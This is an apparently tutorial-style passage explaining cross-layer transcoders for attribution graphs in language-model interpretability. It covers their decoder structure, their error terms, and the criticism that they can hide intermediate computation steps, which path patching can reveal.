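A transcoder for each layer still produces copies when several layers strengthen the same feature. If layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 each add to it in response to the layer before, the graph shows a row of four nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues address this with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer $l$ is then a sum over features from all layers up to $l$:

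$$\hat m^{(l)} = b^{(l)} + \sum_{k \le l} \sum_{s \in \text{layer } k} a_s\, d_s^{\,k \to l}$$

where $b^{(l)}$ is a constant vector. One feature at layer 5 can now account for all four additions. An edge from a feature in layer 5 to one in layer 9 adds up everything the source wrote on the way:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{m=5}^{8} d_s^{\,5 \to m} \cdot e_t$$

This shortens the paths through the graph, because a single edge replaces a row of copies. But a 34-layer model such as Gemma 3-4B would need 595 sets of decoder vectors, compared with 34 for ordinary transcoders.

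Cross-layer transcoders reproduce a model only partly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoders, the resulting model picked the same next token as the original about half the time. To explain a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term for each MLP, equal to the difference between its true output and the predicted one, and keep the attention weights and normalisation from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

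Because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, even a badly trained transcoder would match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The graph is more credible when less of the output depends on the error terms. These terms have edges to later features but none from earlier ones, so a path traced back to an error term stops there.

The main criticism of cross-layer transcoders is that they can take shortcuts that the original model does not. Suppose layer 1 writes $a$, and layer 2 reads $a$ and writes $b$. The transcoder is trained only to predict the output of each MLP, so one feature in layer 1 can write both $a$ and $b$. The edge from layer 1's write to layer 2 then disappears from the graph. This makes the layers seem less dependent on each other than they are, and may hide an intermediate step of the computation.

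This merging is partly intended. When several layers only strengthen the same feature, leaving out the repetition makes the graph easier to read and loses little information. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether later features respond as the graph predicts.

But this check can miss the shortcut in the example. If we remove $a$ in the original model, layer 2 no longer writes $b$. If we switch off the single feature in the replacement, both $a$ and $b$ disappear. The results agree, although the replacement has no second step. Path patching can distinguish the two models. If we remove $a$ only from layer 2's input, the original model stops writing $b$, while the replacement predicts no change, because its feature read the stream before layer 1 wrote anything.
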